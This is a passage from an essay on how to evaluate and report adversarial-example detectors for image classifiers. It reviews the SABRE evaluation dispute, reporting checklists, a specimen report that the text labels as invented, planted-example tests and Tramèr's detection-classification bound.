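The paper's text doesn't match its tables in two places. An appendix gives the faster detector's TPR on CIFAR-10 as 69% to 96%, but the table in that appendix for budgets from 0.05 to 1.0 shows at least 98.8% against every attack. The discussion gives the fully certified detector's FPR as 35% to 41% on a specially built network at a budget of 0.5, but the results table shows 58.5%. The 35% to 41% range belongs to the two approximate detectors, which are not guaranteed to catch every attack. Some sentences may be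 left over from an earlier draft. The tables are the better source for quoting results.

### SABRE: public code with a faulty test

Released code can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. SABRE is a defence that filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras published it at a leading security conference in 2024. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 29% against the strongest earlier defence.

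Carlini (2024) points out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that a correct test could not have produced some of the results in the SABRE paper. SABRE appeared to classify about 93% of images correctly at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image solid grey. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD.

The cause was in the evaluation code. PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient. SABRE's filter had a usable gradient, but the code replaced it with a crude estimate, so the attacks searched in poor directions. When Carlini restored the true gradient and ran the attacks for more steps, SABRE's accuracy under attack fell to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

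Diallo and Patras accepted this result and changed the code. Carlini broke the new version, and the exchange continued until there were four:

| Version | Treatment of pixel values | Accuracy under Carlini's attack |
|---|---|---|
| First | no rounding | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | rounds the input | about 79% on MNIST, 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third | rounds to a few levels inside the filter | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
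| Fourth | no rounding | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

Diallo and Patras's published paper did not mention rounding. They told Carlini that it had always been part of the defence but was too minor to describe. They later removed it and said that the version without rounding matched the original experiments. Carlini notes that these two accounts can't both be true.

Rounding made the defence look strong because it disrupts the gradient. In the second version, the software's approximation of rounding had a gradient that pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. In the third, the gradient was zero, so PGD made no progress and accuracy appeared to be 90%. The second version's 79% on MNIST was real, but it came from turning every pixel black or white. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time against SABRE, while Xu and colleagues had already reported a 13% success rate against this step alone.

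Re-running the code would not have exposed the original fault, because the first version would presumably have reproduced the published scores and passed the test that Olszewski and colleagues used. The fourth version's accuracy under the supplied PGD attack was 100%, while the paper had reported 93%. That difference fails a 5% tolerance and passes a 10% one, but neither result would show that the true accuracy was close to zero.

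Changing the code after publication also makes it hard to tell which version the paper's results describe. Mirkovic and Balenson want researchers to keep updating their artefacts but, as Ballon reports, their proposal would preserve the published version and link every later one to it. Readers could then at least see which version a given score belongs to.

### The inventors' reply

Carlini's paper includes a response from Diallo and Patras to the criticisms of their evaluation. They attribute the higher accuracy under attack to SABRE filtering more strongly when it detects more noise, which also removes noise already in the recording. This could explain why some mild disturbances help, but not why an attack designed to cause errors would keep helping the classifier.

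They accept that a budget of 0.5 allows changes that defeat the defence, but reply that no attack is guaranteed to find them. That is correct, but it supports Carlini's point. If an attack can't find a solution as simple as a grey image, its failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

They also used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work. Carlini objects that the paper never gave this definition and that readers would have assumed the usual one.

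The dispute over the baseline is closer to one about tuning. The SABRE paper compared SABRE with adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and reported that attacks on this baseline succeeded more than 70% of the time, while the published figure for the original method is 11%. Diallo and Patras reply that they used a public implementation and trained the baseline against a PGD attack with 7 steps, while the original researchers used 40.

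Fewer steps may well produce a weaker defence, and a researcher might choose them to save computing time. But the comparison then shows only that SABRE beat a weakened version of adversarial training. Carlini attributes the gap to an incorrect implementation and does not test whether the number of steps explains it. Training the same code with 40 steps would show which explanation is right, because attacks would succeed about 11% of the time if the number of steps caused the gap and far more often if the code did.

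## What should a detector paper report?

A detector paper should report enough for a reader to repeat the test, compare its score with another paper's, and judge whether the attack was strong enough. The table lists the minimum, roughly in order of how much each item can change a result. The last column has examples from earlier sections.

| | What to state | Question it answers | How far it can move a result |
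|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack: knowledge of the detector, steps, step size, restarts | Was the attack strong enough to find the detector's failures? | Detector of Yun and colleagues: from 99.3% of attacks stopped to 20.7% |
| 2 | Norm and ε in pixel units | How much could the attacker change the image? | MagNet: from 0.7% flagged at 8 levels to 100% at 32 |
| 3 | Pixel range, and where normalisation happens | Did the attack really have that budget? | On CIFAR-10, a factor of about 4 in ε |
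| 4 | Calibration set and achieved FPR | How many false alarms did this detection rate cost? | Borji's detector: from 100% flagged to none, with a threshold set on new images |
| 5 | Each method's settings, search range, number of trials and tuning data | Would the baseline have done as well with the same effort? | AmI: from 19% to 97% flagged on one attack |
| 6 | Clipping and rounding | Could the attacked images exist as ordinary files? | AUROC from 100% to 50%, in a constructed example |
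| 7 | Seeds and confidence intervals | Could chance explain the gap? | Usually a few points |
| 8 | Hardware, precision and library versions | Can another team re-run the test, and what does a speed claim mean? | In FP32, a different decision on about 1 image in 100,000 |

Any of the top five can make a good score useless, so their order is partly a matter of judgement. The attack comes first because readers can't correct for a weak one. If a paper states an unusual budget or a high FPR, readers can at least see which comparisons to avoid.

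### Details of the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether an attack succeeds more often, and say that ten or more random starting points work well. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, give a numerical test for whether an attack ran for enough steps. They track the lowest value the attack's objective has reached so far, then divide its fall over the last ten steps by its fall over the whole attack. A result of 1% or more suggests that the attack stopped too early. If the objective falls from 5 to 1 over 100 steps, and 0.2 of that fall comes in the last ten, the result is 5%. Pintor and colleagues mention two flawed evaluations that used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

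Library versions rank low because rounding rarely matters, but a library can also contain a bug. Pintor and colleagues found one in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries, including Foolbox and Torchattacks. The code returned the last image it reached, even if only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. If a paper names the library and version, readers can check later whether such a bug affected its results.

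A budget in pixel units lets readers spot impossible claims. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence published at a leading security conference in 2023. The defence's paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at an L∞ budget of 2.5, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1 lets an attacker replace any image with any other. Measuring the budget on normalised pixels wouldn't explain the result either. With the usual MNIST standard deviation of 0.308, 2.5 becomes 0.77 in pixel units, which is still more than the 0.5 needed to turn every image grey.

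### A completed specimen

The next two tables give an example of a full report, in which the new detector and all the results are invented. The detector flags an image if its features lie far from those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. The baseline is feature squeezing.

| Shared conditions | |
|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-18, 94.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, weights released |
| Pixels | 0 to 1; normalisation inside the model, with means 0.491, 0.482, 0.447 and deviations 0.247, 0.243, 0.262 |
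| Budget | L∞, ε = 8/255 (8 levels), before normalisation; largest change measured, 8 levels |
| Clipping and rounding | Clipped to 0 and 1 after each step; rounded to whole levels at the end, then classified and scored again |
| Images | From the CIFAR-10 test set: 1,000 for tuning, 4,000 for calibration, 5,000 for the final test |
| Standard attack | PGD that ignores the detector; 200 steps of 1/255, 10 random starts; 1,000 final test images that the classifier gets right |
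| Adaptive attack | Separate attack for each detector, with full knowledge of its code, settings and threshold; 500 steps of 0.5/255, 10 random starts; same 1,000 images; code released |
| Machine | One Nvidia A100; FP32 with TF32 off; PyTorch 2.8, CUDA 12.8 |
| Computing time | 60 GPU-hours for the reported runs, 400 for the whole project |

| | New detector | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 12 neighbours, last layer before the output, 20,000 stored images | 5 bits per colour, 3 by 3 median filter, L1 distance |
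| Range searched | 1 to 100 neighbours, 4 layers, 5,000 to 50,000 stored images | 1 to 8 bits, filters from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5, L1 or L2 distance |
| Trials | 40, after about 150 informal ones | 40, including the recommended settings |
| Tuning data | 1,000 tuning images and their Carlini–Wagner versions | Same |
| Best AUROC in tuning | 93.1% | 84.5% (82.9% with the recommended settings) |
| Target FPR on calibration images | 1% | 1% |
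| Achieved FPR on 5,000 new images | 1.1% (0.9% to 1.5%) | 1.0% (0.7% to 1.3%) |
| Standard attacks stopped | 96.0% (94.6% to 97.0%) | 81.0% (78.5% to 83.3%) |
| Adaptive attacks stopped | 23.0% (20.5% to 25.7%) | 9.0% (7.4% to 10.9%) |
| Same, with twice the steps | 22.6% | 8.9% |
| Same, for four classifiers trained with other seeds | 19%, 21%, 24%, 28% | 7%, 8%, 10%, 11% |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. An attack counts as stopped if the classifier still gives the right answer or the detector flags the image. The paper would also release the score of every image, so that readers could draw the ROC curves themselves.

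These entries show that the new detector beats feature squeezing at almost the same FPR, and that even its worst training seed does better than the baseline's best. The adaptive attacks had probably converged, since doubling their steps hardly changes the results. The 150 informal trials are a weakness, because feature squeezing had no equivalent. But retuning improved feature squeezing by only 1.6 points, so more trials would probably not have closed the gap. Neither detector would be much use against an informed attacker, since even the better one misses more than three attacks in four.

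### What existing rules require

Of the three checklists compared here, only the 2019 one by Carlini and colleagues was written for defences against adversarial examples. They ask researchers to describe every attack setting and how they chose it, to release code and trained models with a list of dependencies, and to plot an ROC curve if the defence can reject inputs. They also want papers to quote the accuracy of earlier defences under later, stronger attacks, so a defence that originally reported 99% but was later reduced to 80% should be quoted at 80%. This is sensible, but it can favour a new detector that hasn't yet faced an equally strong attack.

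NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a checklist for all papers. The 2026 version asks for hyperparameters and how the authors chose them, scripts for both the new method and the baselines, and error bars. It also asks for the processor type, memory and running time, and asks whether the project needed more computing than the reported experiments. The last answer could reveal heavy tuning, though not which method received it. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist, but authors can generally answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason.

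The 2026 *Submission instructions* for the security conference USENIX Security require artefacts from accepted papers to be permanently available unless the reviewers accept a reason for withholding them. USENIX's *Badges* explains that the basic badge doesn't require the code to work. Authors who want an optional badge, for working code or reproduced results, must also submit an appendix that lists the hardware, software and configuration and explains how to reproduce each major claim.

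| Rules | Pixel normalisation | Hardware | Baseline tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2019 | No item; a precise threat model and all attack settings | No item; software dependencies only | No item; earlier defences quoted at their true strength |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | No item; all details needed to understand the results | Processor, memory, running time, total computing | Hyperparameters, how authors chose them, and scripts for baselines; no explicit request for the number of trials or equal effort |
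| USENIX Security, 2026 | No item | Full description, for optional badges only | No item |

A paper could therefore satisfy all three sets of rules without saying whether its ε refers to pixels or normalised values. The NeurIPS and USENIX Security rules are most specific about hardware, which affects scores least. IEEE S&P, another security conference, goes further and requires code submitted for evaluation to run on public research infrastructure.

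The newest security rules, USENIX's 2027 guidance on machine-learning papers, require a threat model (a description of the attacker and the parts of the system under attack) but don't mention normalisation, tuning or adaptive attacks. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* invited replications for 2026, but USENIX no longer accepts them as a separate kind of submission for 2027.

Adding items to a checklist does not guarantee a sound evaluation. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not satisfy them all. Pintor and colleagues cite later work that found flaws in the evaluations of 13 defences published after the checklist. A complete report is still useful because it lets other people test the evaluation.

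### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, the detector may be robust or the attack may be weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by running the attack on a modified classifier that certainly has an adversarial example. If the attack can't find it, its failure on the original classifier is poor evidence of robustness.

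They start with an ordinary image and make two sets of randomly altered copies. Copies in the inner set lie well within the budget ε, for instance within 4 levels of the original if ε is 8. Copies in the boundary set lie exactly ε away. They replace only the classifier's last layer, and train the new one to tell the two sets apart. If it separates them perfectly, every boundary copy is an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and gets a different answer from the original. Otherwise they skip the image.

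The original attack is then run on this new classifier with its settings unchanged. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy to be informative.

Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples must fool the classifier without being flagged. But the detector may rarely flag anything near the new classifier's boundary, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version reverses the detector's decision, so the attack must find an example that the detector flags. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

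Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of them detectors, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two:

| | Original test score | Problem | Reported accuracy under attack | With a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence by Sarkar and colleagues | 0.04 | Part of the network kept changing during the attack | 60.15% | 1% or less |
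| Detector by Yang and colleagues, at an FPR of 5% | 0.26 regular, 0.63 inverted | Attack ignored the detector | 99% | Below 12% |

The improved attacks scored 1.0 on the first defence and 0.99 on the second. For the first, the researchers froze the changing part of the network and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75.

The test recognised 11 of the 13 evaluations as weak. Since all 13 defences turned out to be breakable, this figure measures how often the test catches a weak evaluation. It doesn't estimate how many published evaluations are weak. In one of the two cases the test missed, the attack moved images away from the class the classifier had predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected mistakes. The modified classifier makes no mistakes on ordinary images, so the test didn't reveal this fault. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the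 time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

A low score doesn't prove that an attack is useless. Four of the 13 improved attacks broke their defences but scored below 0.95, perhaps because even stronger attacks exist.

The test has its own settings, such as the number of inner and boundary copies. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a hard version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. This gives researchers some freedom to help their own attack pass, so they should report the final settings and the success rate of random changes. To run the test on someone else's evaluation, a reader needs the trained classifier, the detector and its threshold, and the exact attack.

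### What a detector implies about classifiers

Readers can also check a detector's claimed robustness using only the numbers in the paper. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector for attacks of size ε could, in principle, build a robust classifier for attacks of size ε/2. If that classifier would be far better than any known one, the claim about the detector deserves suspicion.

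Suppose a system, consisting of a classifier and a detector, is robust around an ordinary image x. It accepts x and labels it correctly, and for every altered image within ε it either gives the correct label or flags the image. The new classifier receives an altered image x̂, at most ε/2 from x, and works as follows:

1. If the system accepts x̂, return its label. This label is correct because x̂ lies within ε of x.
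2. If the system flags x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is within that distance.
3. Return the label of the accepted image, x′. This label is also correct, because x′ lies within ε of x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The same argument explains why a code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including L∞ and L2. It doesn't cover the usual measure of a visible patch, its number of neighbouring pixels.

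Nobody could run this classifier in practice. With a search radius of 4 levels, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because the new classifier needs no extra training data and nobody knows how to gain robustness just by using more computation on each image. Existing robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but much lower accuracy on attacked new ones.

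To apply the theorem, a reader needs the share of images on which the whole system is robust. Papers seldom report this, but it is at least

1 − (FPR + FNR + classifier's error on ordinary images),

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of attacks that the detector misses. For one detector on CIFAR-10, by Raghuram and colleagues, these were at most 20%, 19% and 5% at an L2 budget of 4, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at a budget of 2. The detector's evaluation had included an adaptive attack, so Tramèr concluded that the attack was probably too weak.

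Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best one then available. The table lists four of the 14. The last one in the table, by Roth and colleagues, runs statistical tests on the classifier's outputs.

| Detector | Test | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2, ε = 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
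| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2, ε = 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as claims about every attack within the budget. The check would not count against a paper that claimed only to detect those particular attacks. The gaps also vary, and one of the 12 detectors exceeded the best classifier by only 2 points (7% against 5%). A later classifier might already have closed that gap, so anyone using the check now should compare with current classifiers.

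The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that flags an image whenever another image within ε/2 would get a different label. The best provable results fit this relationship well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

In the specimen, the result of the check depends on the attack. Against the standard attack, the new detector has an FNR of 4%, an FPR of 1.1% and a classifier error of 6%, so its robust accuracy would be at least 89%. That is well above the 79% of the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, and would be a warning sign if the paper reported no other attack. Against the adaptive attack, the FNR is 77% and this lower bound drops to 16%, which is not surprising because it is far below 79%.

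The detector of Roth and colleagues shows why both checks are useful. Its claim was modest enough to pass Tramèr's comparison, but its evaluation failed the planted-example test, and other researchers had already broken it. Readers can't apply either check to a paper that reports only AUROC, because the planted-example test needs a threshold and Tramèr's comparison needs an FPR with a matching FNR. The ε conversion also affects Tramèr's comparison. If the real budget was 2/255 instead of 8/255, the right comparison is with classifiers at 1/255, where high accuracy is much less surprising.

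### Length, cost and secrecy

The specimen would take about a page, which could go in an appendix if a conference paper has no room for it in the main text. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages but sets no limit for appendices. USENIX allows unlimited appendices at submission but limits the final version to 20 pages in total. But reviewers don't have to read optional appendices, so the budget, the achieved FPR and the result of the adaptive attack belong in the main text.

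A more serious objection is the amount of computing required. Recording the pixel range or the number of trials takes almost none, but retuning baselines, training with several seeds and restarting attacks can take a lot. Researchers can reduce this by running some checks on a sample. Carlini and colleagues ask for a plot of attack success against the number of steps on at least a few inputs, and for random starting points to be tried at least once. When a full experiment would take too much computing, researchers can say so and make a narrower claim. NeurIPS gives excessive computing requirements as an example of an acceptable reason for omitting error bars.

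Incomplete reporting also creates work for other researchers. Carlini and colleagues mention that researchers re-evaluating defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should remain secure when the attacker knows everything about it except a key. It is the usual answer in security to the worry, which some developers have, that publishing a detector's details will help attackers. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker can't work out by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for each image qualify, but a fixed set of numbers added to the classifier's output does not, because an attacker can compare the output with the expected one and subtract the difference.

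A paper on a detector with a secret key, such as the one that rounds pixels to primes, can therefore describe fully how the defender draws the key without revealing the key in use. A company could also publish the whole ROC curve without saying which threshold it uses. Hiding the number of trials used to tune a baseline seems unlikely to protect anyone.

Some code or data can't be made public. USENIX recommends restricted access for sensitive artefacts and expects authors to publish the rest. For 2027, it asks authors to let reviewers see artefacts in confidence where possible, even if they can't release them later. Researchers could give reviewers the same confidential access to a commercial detector. Outsiders still couldn't check it, so its scores would deserve less weight than a public detector's.

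### Why adaptive attacks remain necessary

A paper can report every item and still use a weak attack. The two checks catch some of these cases, but passing them doesn't show that a detector is robust. Pintor and colleagues say the same of their own indicators and compare them to software tests, which can reveal known faults but can't prove that a program has none.

Detectors need to be tested with adaptive attacks because a robust detector has to catch every altered image that fools the classifier within the budget, and there may be an enormous number of them. A standard attack finds only a few of these images, and it chooses them without regard to the detector. Even if the detector flags them all, it may miss others that the attack wasn't designed to find. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for those, and needs to find only one to succeed.

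When an attack ignores the detector, Pintor and colleagues describe it as an attack on a different system, the classifier alone. They propose counting the images that fool the classifier but not the full system. A high count could mean that the detector works or that the attack was aimed at the wrong target. Only an attack on the full system can show which. In the specimen, the standard attack fails on 96% of images and the adaptive one on 23%, so most of the apparent protection came from attacking only the classifier.

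Carlini and colleagues go further and see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even then, and they now discourage researchers from citing their paper to justify such tests. This position seems too strict where an operator faces one widely shared attack tool, but a paper on that case has to limit its claim to that tool and also report results against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

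Researchers usually design the adaptive attack against their own detector, even though they have good reason to hope the attack fails. Carlini and colleagues advise them to try as hard as they can to break the detector once its design is finished. Independent attempts are better evidence, but they are scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones.
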